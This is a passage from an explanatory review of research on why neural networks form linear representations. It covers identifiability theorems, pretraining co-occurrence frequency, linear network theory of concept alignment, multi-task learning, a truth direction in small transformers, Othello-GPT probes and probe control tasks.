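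Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on LLaMA-2 by taking the same sentences in two languages and averaging the differences between their final activation vectors. As the theory predicts, the French–Spanish difference aligned better with the output-vector directions for similar language pairs than with those for unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. They regard this as strong support for their theory. That seems generous, because they expected an almost perfect match in the simplified model and found a much looser one in natural language.

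They also conclude that linear structure is a by-product of learning probabilities and does not depend on a particular architecture. Their model needs no hidden layers, but its scores must be dot products, which are part of the architecture. The last layer is the simplest case of the architectural argument, because the only reader is linear and there is no later layer to decode anything. The training objective and gradient descent add a reason for different word pairs to share the same direction.

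### Recovering the factors behind the data

Identifiability theory, a related body of work, is about when a network must recover the factors that produced its data. For example, images might come from a process that chooses an object, a size and a position, then turns these factors into pixels by an unknown nonlinear function. The network applies another nonlinear function to turn the pixels into an activation vector. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the two functions together form a linear map, so that each factor corresponds to a direction in activation space.

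Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved such a theorem for ordinary classifiers. They describe the factors of an image by a vector z of length 1, and assume the following:

- Each class has a central vector v, and the probability density of an image's factors within the class is proportional to exp(κ v · z). A larger κ makes the cluster tighter.
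- Different factors always produce different images.
- There are enough classes, and their central vectors are well spread out.
- Training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss.

The reason for the result is the log-odds formula again. If two classes are equally common, their true log-odds for an image are κz · (v₁ − v₂). The network's log-odds are h · (w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are its output vectors for the two classes. At the lowest possible loss these must be equal:

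h · (w₁ − w₂) = κz · (v₁ − v₂)

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. With enough classes, the equations determine h, and because they are linear in both h and z, h must be a linear function of z.

Much of this linearity comes from the assumption about the data. If the log-odds depended linearly on the squares of the factors instead, the same reasoning would make h linear in the squares. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a direction for every factor a person might name. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) admit that it is itself "somewhat controversial" to assume that some process generates the data from hidden factors. They argue that the theory also works if we treat the factors as quantities extracted from the data, as long as we can recover them from the network's representation.

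On simulated data with five factors and 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation vector explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. With 20 factors it explained 82%, and with very tight clusters (κ = 50) only 66%. So a trained network can fall well short of what the theorem predicts even when the data match its assumptions. With two other distributions for the factors, which don't match the assumptions, the map explained 85% and 99.6% of the variance, so the theorem can still be approximately right in such cases.

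Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to classify objects in standard image collections and tried to read the other factors linearly. In Shapes 3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes, the correlation between an object's true size and the size read linearly was 0.99 for a convolutional network and 0.21 for the raw pixels. They left out periodic factors such as orientation, which a network may arrange on a curve.

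The theorem doesn't obviously explain the impressive size result. Klindt and colleagues note that it requires all the factors to matter for the task. Shapes 3D contains every shape in every size, so an object's size doesn't help the network classify its shape. The final classifier doesn't need to read size either, so the architectural argument doesn't explain the result any better.

For real photographs, they tested two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Most of the properties that human annotators had marked were linearly readable at better than chance. But some, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, were also readable from an untrained network or the raw pixels, so training doesn't explain why those were readable.

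### What the proofs leave open in earlier layers

Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park, Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the last layer, because both papers define the model by a softmax over dot products with its final activation vector. The classifier theorem has the same limit, because its h is the input to the linear classifier.

Suppose two networks both need the exclusive-or of h₁ and h₂ to predict the next word. One stores it as a direction from layer 5 onwards, while the other carries h₁ and h₂ separately and computes the exclusive-or in its last MLP block. If both produce the same final activation vector, they give the same probabilities and have the same loss. The output-layer theorems therefore give no reason to expect training to produce the first network rather than the second. The architectural argument does give a reason if layers between layer 5 and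 the end need the exclusive-or.

The theorems might extend a little to earlier layers, because what those layers write to the residual stream can directly change the final word scores. If layer 10 has computed evidence for "queen", it can lower the loss by writing along a direction that raises the score of "queen". But this applies only to features directly relevant to predicting the next word. Many features in the middle layers, where linear structure tends to be strongest, are intermediate results.

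### How often the training text mentions a pair

Some factual relations are represented linearly and others are not, even though the same layers process both, so neither the objective nor the architecture explains the difference. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training text. They studied relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument.

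For each relation, they tried to replace the model's computation with a single linear map plus a constant:

o ≈ Ws + c

Here s is the subject's activation vector in a middle layer, and o is the final activation vector from which the model predicts the object. To find W, the researchers measured how small changes in s affect o and averaged the result over eight examples. They then tested whether they could use the map to edit s and change the model's answer. For example, an edit to the vector for Miles Davis might aim to make the model name the guitar as his instrument. They called the proportion of successful edits the map's causality.

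Hernandez and others had introduced this method and found that it worked much better for some relations than for others. According to Merullo and colleagues, a linear map could approximate the relation for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for under 30% of stars and their constellations.

Merullo and colleagues tested 24 relations in three open models: OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They searched about 2 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training data and counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sequence. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of these co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared at all and 0.59 for the object. How often the pair appears together therefore seems to matter more than how often either one appears overall.

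Above a certain number of co-occurrences, average causality exceeded 0.9, the study's cutoff for nearly perfect linearity. This threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model apparently needed more examples, though three models are too few to establish an effect of size. Relations that had passed the threshold were very likely to be linear even after only 41 billion tokens of training. This suggests that how often the pairs appear matters more than how long the model trains.

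A model can also recall a relation's facts accurately without having a good linear map for the relation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together only 21 times on average. One possibility is that the model stores rare facts separately, with different neurons responding to different stars, and learns a shared map only for relations that appear often in the training data. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls such facts. For most relations, accuracy and causality were close, differing by 11 percentage points or less on average in the final model.

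A linear map can fit poorly even when the model stores the answer as a direction, because the map has to approximate everything the model does between a middle layer and the output. If an MLP block in between looks up a star's constellation by a nonlinear computation and writes the answer as a direction, the next layer can still read it in one step. The results are therefore better evidence about how the model gets from subject to object than about how it stores the object, which makes them less of a challenge to the architectural argument than they might seem.

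Frequency may not cause linear representations. Relations that people write about often, such as countries and capitals, may also be more regular than relations they rarely mention. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that linear codes for common concepts may be easier to find with current methods. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42, though co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text expresses a fact such as "a person who researches history is a historian".

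Merullo and colleagues also used their measures of linearity, together with the model's confidence and accuracy, to predict word counts for held-out relations. About 70% of the predictions for how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten, but predictions for how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. The result for pairs fits poorly with an explanation based on co-occurrence, although the pair counts were tightly clustered, which makes the average hard to improve on.

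The direct test would be to retrain the same architecture on text that mentions stars and their constellations thousands of times. Merullo and colleagues made no causal claims because retraining language models this way is too expensive. But with small networks and artificial data, researchers can change the data or the objective, keep the architecture fixed, and observe when directions form.

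## How linear directions form in controlled training

The best-known small networks with linear codes are poor evidence that training favors such codes. In the pentagon experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the network multiplied five feature values by a matrix to get two numbers, and applied a ReLU only afterwards, when it recovered the features. The two numbers therefore formed a weighted sum of representation vectors for any matrix, trained or untrained. The experiment shows how training arranges feature directions when there are fewer dimensions than features, but not whether training would produce a linear code if the network could also learn a nonlinear one.

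More informative experiments give the network a choice, or change one possible cause at a time and measure what happens to the directions.

### Two concepts in a linear network

In *How are linear representations learned?*, William Yang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham study objects with two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). This gives four classes, each with an average activation vector. Subtracting the average for red circles from the average for red squares gives the shape direction among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second shape direction. Concept alignment, α, is the cosine similarity between the two. The directions point the same way at α = 1, are perpendicular at α = 0, and point in opposite ways at α = −1. Yang and colleagues show that α = 1 is equivalent to the definition of a linear representation used by Park, Jiang and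 their colleagues.

One can always split the four averages into an overall mean, a shape part S, a colour part C and an interaction part I. The interaction is added for red squares and blue circles and subtracted for the other two classes, so it encodes the exclusive-or of shape and colour. The shape direction is then 2(S + I) among red objects and 2(S − I) among blue ones. If S and I are perpendicular,

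α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of I divided by the squared length of S.

Shape can still be easy to read when α is low. If the three parts are perpendicular, a reading vector along S returns the shape of red and blue objects equally well. Apart from the constant mean, the layer also has a linear representation of three features: shape, colour and their exclusive-or. Alignment is stricter than linear accessibility because it requires a change of shape to have the same effect on the activation vector in every colour.

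Yang and colleagues solved the training of a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Its inputs and its targets can each contain an interaction, with ratios νx and νy. They assumed that the three parts are perpendicular in both, and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. However long the formulas for the whole course of training, the alignment at the end is simple:

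α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

For example, let νx = 0.64 and νy = 0.25. The earlier formula gives an alignment of 0.22 for the inputs and 0.60 for the targets. The square root of 0.64 × 0.25 is 0.4, so the hidden layer's alignment ends at 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

If either ratio is zero, α ends at 1. Ordinary labels, with one output for shape and one for colour, contain no interaction, so this network always learns parallel directions from them. Yang and colleagues expect more interaction in a language model's targets, because the next word is a random draw rather than a designed label.

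The square root comes from how each part grows in the hidden layer. While a part is still weak, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, the rate for the interaction is only 0.16 times the rate for shape, so shape gets far ahead. Growth slows once the output layer can use both parts well, because little error remains. Each part's strength is then proportional to the square root of the same product, so the ratio of the interaction to shape settles at √0.16, or 0.4.

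### Initial weights and depth

Smaller initial weights prolong the exponential phase, so α can rise well above its final value before it falls back. If shape and the interaction start out equally strong in the hidden layer, α starts at zero. With the ratios above, the exact solution for α then peaks at about 0.99 if their initial strength is 0.001 in the model's units, and at about 0.50 if it is 1, before declining towards 0.43 in both cases. The time α spends near 1 grows without limit as the initial weights shrink. A network with almost parallel directions may therefore lose them if it is trained for longer.

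Adding hidden layers brings the last of them closer to the targets. The table continues the example.

| Where | ν | α |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Only hidden layer | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Last of four hidden layers | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Last of nine hidden layers | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Targets | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Depth increases alignment here only because the targets are more aligned than the inputs. If we swapped the two ratios, a deeper network would end with less alignment. Within a single network, α either only rises or only falls from the first layer to the last, so the theory can't produce a peak in the middle layers, where language models tend to have their clearest linear codes.

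Yang and colleagues tested the predictions in more realistic networks by training small image networks on red and blue cubes and spheres from Shapes 3D, with 20 runs per setting. Size, orientation and background colours varied at random. The highest alignment reached during training was lower when the initial weights were larger. The final alignment was higher in deeper networks, and in later layers of the same network. It is encouraging that these effects went in the predicted directions, because the networks contain ReLUs and break most of the theory's assumptions. We can't tell from these results whether the formula gives the right numbers for such networks.

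### What the nonlinearity does

A single ReLU neuron shows how a nonlinearity can disturb alignment. Let its pre-activation be the sum of a shape term (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and a color term (+1 for red, −1 for blue).

| Object | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, changing a circle into a square adds 2 to the neuron's value, whether the object is red or blue. After the ReLU, the same change adds 2 for a red object and nothing for a blue one. The neuron has computed "red and square", which contains an interaction between colour and shape.

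In a very wide layer with random weights, if shape and colour are equally strong, a ReLU lowers an alignment of 1 to 0.47. Yang and colleagues prove that in wide layers of this kind neither ReLU nor erf, a smooth S-shaped function, can raise a positive α, and that both generally lower it. Erf doesn't lower it in this example because it treats positive and negative pre-activations symmetrically. The proof assumes that the pre-activations are distributed like random draws from a bell curve, but training can produce a different distribution. For instance, a neuron whose input depends only on shape responds to shape identically in both colours, with or without a ReLU.

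The choice of nonlinearity also affects what the network learns. Networks with erf end up close to the linear formula if their pre-activations stay small enough and the penalty on the output weights is weak. What ReLU networks learn depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. With ordinary labels, where νy = 0, a linear network reaches α = 1 regardless of the inputs. In the symmetric case that Yang and colleagues solve for ReLU, the pre-activations reach 1 only if νx is at most 1. At νx = 2.7 they end at about 0.2, and as νx increases further they approach −1.

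This helps explain an earlier result by Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes. With tanh, another S-shaped function, the hidden layer took on the structure of the labels, and its directions became more parallel. With ReLU, it kept more of the structure of the inputs. A linear classifier could read the two trained classes from both kinds of network, but other groupings of the clusters became easier to read during training in the ReLU networks and harder in the tanh networks.

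They traced the difference between ReLU and tanh neurons to the gradients. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so one that initially responds to a single cluster specialises in that cluster. A tanh neuron learns little from inputs it already responds to strongly and more from the rest of the class, so it tends to end up responding to the whole class.

Yang and colleagues also removed nonlinearities from trained transformers. For each layer of DINOv3, a large image model, they replaced the nonlinearity in the MLP block with a function that leaves its input unchanged, and measured shape alignment in that layer's output. Alignment rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, they changed only the last MLP block and examined 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each.

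| Gemma 4, average over 18 directions | Unchanged | Nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment between word pairs | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Alignment rose for all 18 directions, but only slightly, so the nonlinearity is not the main reason that alignment is so far below 1. Probe accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The probes were about 94% accurate although alignment averaged 0.2, so a concept can be easy to read even when its direction varies a lot from one word pair to the next.

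These findings support part of the explanation that linear representations come from the linear parts of a network. Linear maps keep parallel directions parallel, while nonlinearities tend to make them less so. But the network in the exact theory has only linear maps, and it can still end anywhere between α = −1 and α = 1, depending on the data. Linear maps alone are therefore not enough to give a concept the same direction in every context. The inputs or the targets must also combine the concepts roughly additively.

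### Carrying a lesson over to a new context

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect linear codes. A layer can produce them by template matching, the next layer can read them in one step, and they may be statistically efficient, meaning that a network can learn more from each example. A network that generalises only locally has to learn about blue squares from similar objects. If shape has the same direction in both colours, weights learned from red objects also work for blue ones. Elhage and colleagues credited the efficiency argument mainly to Yoshua Bengio.

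Yang and colleagues derived a formula for how well such a lesson carries over. Take a probe whose reading vector is the shape direction among red objects, and use it on blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−r × α)

Here r is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, divided by twice the spread of blue objects along the probe. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. The table uses r = 2.

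| α | Error on blue objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.43 | 20% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 98% |

At α = 0 the probe performs at chance, although a probe trained on blue objects might be very accurate. The formula assumes a threshold midway between the two blue averages, so it measures only whether the direction carries over to blue objects. In practice, setting that threshold would require some blue examples.

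Aligned directions would clearly help a neuron in the next layer, just as they help the probe, but this doesn't guarantee that training produces them. Gradient descent reduces the error on the examples it is given, and if all four classes appear equally often, being able to handle an unseen class doesn't reduce that error. The efficiency argument is more convincing for a language model, which rarely sees the same passage twice, so an update that also helps in other contexts lowers the loss on upcoming text. Even so, none of the experiments described here isolates this effect. In the linear network, the alignment comes from the structure of the inputs and targets, and the theory explains it without reference to unseen combinations.

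### Training on many tasks at once

The tasks a network learns can also determine whether linear directions form. Johnston and Fusi (2023) showed this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* by changing the tasks while keeping the network and its inputs the same. They described each stimulus by five hidden variables and used a separate network to scramble these into a sparse code that spread over nearly 200 dimensions. From this code, the main network learned several yes-or-no tasks at once, each of which divided the space of the five variables with a randomly placed flat boundary.

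To test for consistent directions, they fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer using half of the space and tested it on the other half. Classifiers fitted directly to the scrambled inputs did well in the half they were trained on but much worse in the other. Once the network had been trained on eight tasks, accuracy from its last hidden layer exceeded 90% in the unseen half. With nine tasks, a linear regression could also predict the variables' actual values there, explaining more than 80% of their variance, although the network had received only yes-or-no labels.

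The hidden layer could have kept the scrambled code, which had so many dimensions that a linear classifier could already perform the tasks on it. Johnston and Fusi attribute the change to the structure of the targets. However many tasks there are, their answers all depend on the same five variables and are correlated with each other, so training strengthens a part of the hidden layer with about five dimensions. With fewer tasks than variables, training strengthens fewer dimensions, and a network trained on a single task collapsed the stimuli onto one line.

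They then replaced the flat boundaries with grids, dividing the space into boxes and labeling each box "yes" or "no" at random. Consistent directions for the five variables no longer formed. When they mixed the two kinds of task, 15 flat-boundary tasks were enough to keep the directions, even alongside more than 45 grid tasks.

The same architecture represents the five variables as directions in one case but not the other, which is strong evidence against an explanation based on architecture alone. This result is expected if a network makes the information that later layers read linearly readable. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden layer for every task, so even a grid task needs a vector that reads out its answer. The five variables get directions when they are a convenient way to supply the answers.

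Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) proved part of this in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. Their network has one hidden layer and learns to output several yes-or-no concepts from equally many examples of every combination. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. For a range of input structures, including mutually perpendicular inputs, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss gives each concept perfectly parallel directions in the hidden layer. This holds for ReLU and two broad families of other nonlinearities.

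Wang and colleagues point out that a linear decoder doesn't need parallel directions, so high accuracy alone would not lead to this result. The theorem also shows that the loss of alignment in wide random layers is avoidable, since the parallel directions appear after the nonlinearity. However, it describes the best possible weights and doesn't guarantee that training finds them. In the image networks of Yang and colleagues, alignment often levelled off well below 1.

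Noise in the inputs can also contribute. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel gave networks a series of noisy, scrambled observations of a hidden point and asked which side of each of several boundaries it was on. When the observations are noisy, the best answer is a probability that depends on the point's distance from the boundary. A point that appears to be half a standard error from a boundary has a 69% chance of being on the side where it appears to be, and at two standard errors the chance is 98%. A network that gives accurate probabilities must therefore have estimated the distances, and two distances are enough to locate a point in a plane. Without noise, the correct answers are all 0 or 1 and contain no information about distance.

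Vafidis and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier must encode an estimate of the point if there are at least as many tasks as hidden variables, the boundaries point in sufficiently different directions, and there is some noise. The estimate is approximately linear in the network's state because of both the output layer and the task. The output layer applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum, and the task's curve relating distance from a boundary to probability closely resembles a sigmoid.

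In recurrent networks trained on points in a plane, a linear decoder fitted to three quarters of the plane explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% when fitted to the whole plane. Small transformers did well with only two tasks. More noise in training improved generalisation to the unseen quarter but made the networks worse at the training tasks.

### Easy and hard features

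A network can use two features in the same way and still represent them with very different directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 inputs, each zero or one. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (an extended exclusive-or). It learned both perfectly and used the same kind of output neuron to read each from the last hidden layer.

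The easy feature nevertheless explained far more of the variation in that layer, over 50% compared with about 5% for the hard feature, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. Both directions affected the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature and added it to the activation vector. This could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. Only extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction also changed the answer for the easy feature.

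The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute the exclusive-or of A and B as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Each way produces different intermediate results, which remain in the hidden layer alongside the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. The gap closed completely when they counted all of these patterns and trained the network on the hard feature first.

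Several architectures, including transformers, tended to represent features more strongly when they were easier to learn, but there were exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The bias also reversed slightly in some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

This experiment is limited evidence about why directions form, because a linear output layer can be accurate only if both features are linearly readable just before it. The easy feature was already readable with at least 98% accuracy in the last hidden layer of an untrained network, so its direction needed hardly any learning. The experiment is more useful as a warning about evidence from other networks. A method that looks for the directions with the most variance will find easy and common features first. It may miss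 a feature the network uses just as much, and the features it finds will tend to have the simplest codes.

### A direction for truth

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which features the network had to report. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, instead trained a small transformer to predict the next token, and a direction for truth formed without any truth labels. Each training sequence contained a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, like "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A wrong first attribute therefore means that the second is random, so a model that detects the error can avoid a confident mistake on the second.

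The model had one attention head, a normalisation step and no MLP block, and it had to learn 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Within 1,000 batches of training, it had memorised the correct attributes, but it also predicted them with great confidence after a false statement. A linear probe could not tell true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, when it suddenly became able to, and the model's misplaced confidence fell at about the same time. The delay is not surprising, because false sequences were so rare that knowing whether a sequence was true saved only about 0.08 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit if half had been false.

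Ravfogel and colleagues traced the direction that separates true from false statements to the normalisation step. Attention adds the vectors of the first subject and its attribute. Training makes these vectors nearly cancel when the pair is correct, so their sum is short for a true statement and longer for a false one. The longer sums point in a different direction for each wrong pair. A linear probe therefore fails before normalisation, because the false statements surround the true ones.

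Dividing each vector by its length can make true and false statements linearly separable. Suppose every vector has a fixed part of length 1, and a false statement adds a perpendicular part of length 2. Before normalisation, the dot product with the fixed part is 1 for both. After normalisation, it is still 1 for a true statement but 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, so the fixed part can now serve as a reading vector for truth. In a simplified version of the model, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists at the first attribute with normalisation but not without it.

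A nonlinearity can create a direction as well as weaken one. Truth in this model is a comparison between two tokens, and as with exclusive-or, some nonlinear step has to make it linearly readable. The truth direction may also be partly a by-product. Normalisation enlarges what remains of a short vector, which makes the model's predictions sharper after true statements without the output layer having to read truth separately. In the simplified version, with fixed attention weights, the direction appeared even when all the training sequences were true and it had no use. In the full model, it appeared when as few as 0.1% of the sequences were false, but not when all were true.

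The experiment depends on false statements occurring together, and there is some evidence that they do. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained transformers with MLP blocks on ordinary sentences about facts, each paired with another of the same truth value. These models again memorised first and formed a truth direction later.

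The researchers consider their mechanism one of several possible ones and don't expect large language models to work in exactly this way. But Llama-3-8B's response to false context was consistent with their hypothesis. After two false sentences, it gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements to layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

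## What probes and interventions find in trained networks

Retraining a large network to find out why a direction formed is usually too expensive, so most evidence about large networks comes from probes and interventions on networks that are already trained. If the architectural argument is right, a feature will be linearly accessible wherever later layers use it. Testing this requires a probe to check whether the feature is linearly accessible and an intervention to check whether the network uses it.

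### The first linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of several vision networks and trained it to predict the class of the image, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, the probe error fell at every block of layers but one, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

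Deeper layers make information about the image easier to use, but they don't add any, because each layer computes its output from the one before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. Someone deciding whether to run could use the photograph but not the code.

The network's own classifier reads the last layer linearly, so training pushes the classes to be linearly separable there. Training doesn't directly push earlier layers to do the same, so the steady improvement from layer to layer before the last one is the more interesting result. But some of that improvement may not require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, untrained random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU.

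### The Othello prediction

The best-known test of the linear representation hypothesis uses the Othello network from an earlier section. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, never the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. For another version, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. That version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

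Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons reduced the error to 1.7%, but on an untrained network it was barely more accurate than a linear probe.

The network also seemed to use this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output was a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

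The network appeared to use the colours but store them in a nonlinear code. Alternatively, it might have stored some other features linearly, with the nonlinear probe computing the colours from them. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted the second explanation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a nonlinear code. Nanda doesn't mention Olah saying which features they would be.

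Nanda found them after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. One responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Since the players alternate, the neuron was detecting "theirs on D1 and mine on E2". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on these categories. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

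| Method | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state for that square and move number | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

Even the 75% accuracy overstates how well a linear probe can read colour. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would score about 75%. As explained earlier, colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe was computing this exclusive-or.

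To test whether the network uses ownership, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
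|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a single vector per layer worked at least as well as the elaborate method. The edits have to cover enough layers, probably because later layers can otherwise still use information from before the edit.

The network's representation of the board does not fully explain how it plays. From about the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. With few empty squares left, it may find legal moves by simpler rules. Editing the represented board still worked in these positions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits, so the network seems to combine several methods.

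Olah's prediction was risky because the published evidence pointed the other way and a researcher who knew the network well disagreed. The new categories also left little room to fit the data after the fact. They differ from the old ones only in depending on whose turn it is, and this change applies to every square. If researchers could relabel each square separately, some relabelling might well fit by accident. Ownership also determines which moves are legal, so researchers could have chosen it from the rules of the game without looking at any activations.

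The prediction would have been even riskier if it had named the features. Because it didn't, supporters of the hypothesis could have kept looking if nobody had found any. Nanda and colleagues also admit that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that computes gravity, with a neuron that outputs the squared distance between two objects. One can call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. The architectural argument favours the second description, because the next step of the calculation needs squared distance.

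Later work suggests that the result holds in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for ownership and finds that linear probes succeed even in a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout, though that conclusion doesn't depend on the representation being linear.

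### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues separate two claims that papers on linear representation often run together. The first is about formation: some linear map recovers the feature from a particular layer, with an average error below a stated limit on a stated set of inputs. The second is about use: changing the feature in that layer changes the output as it would if the input had really been different. (Their condition for formation is close to linear accessibility, except that it limits the average error and not the worst case.)

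A probe can recover a feature that the next layer doesn't use. Suppose a layer outputs h = (z₁, z₂), but every neuron in the next layer has a weight of zero on z₂. A probe can recover z₂ perfectly, but editing z₂ has no effect.

Interventions can mislead too. A strong edit may push activations far outside their normal range and change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. Editing along a probe's direction can also change other features, because a probe finds a reading vector, while the edit should add a representation vector. In the earlier example with representation vectors 53 degrees apart, b₁ = (1, −0.75) reads z₁ exactly, but adding b₁ to the activation vector raises the reading of z₁ by 1.56 and lowers that of z₂ by 0.94. To change only z₁, one must add a₁ = (1, 0).

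In Othello-GPT, edits along the probe directions hardly disturbed anything else, so the directions for different squares are probably close to perpendicular. This is plausible because the network has 512 dimensions and the board has only 64 squares.

### Control tasks

A probe has adjustable weights, so it can learn a task that the network never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation vector in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" had the same meaningless tag wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus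 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags, because a word's identity is easy to read from its vector.

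Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but their selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy came from word identity being easier to read there.

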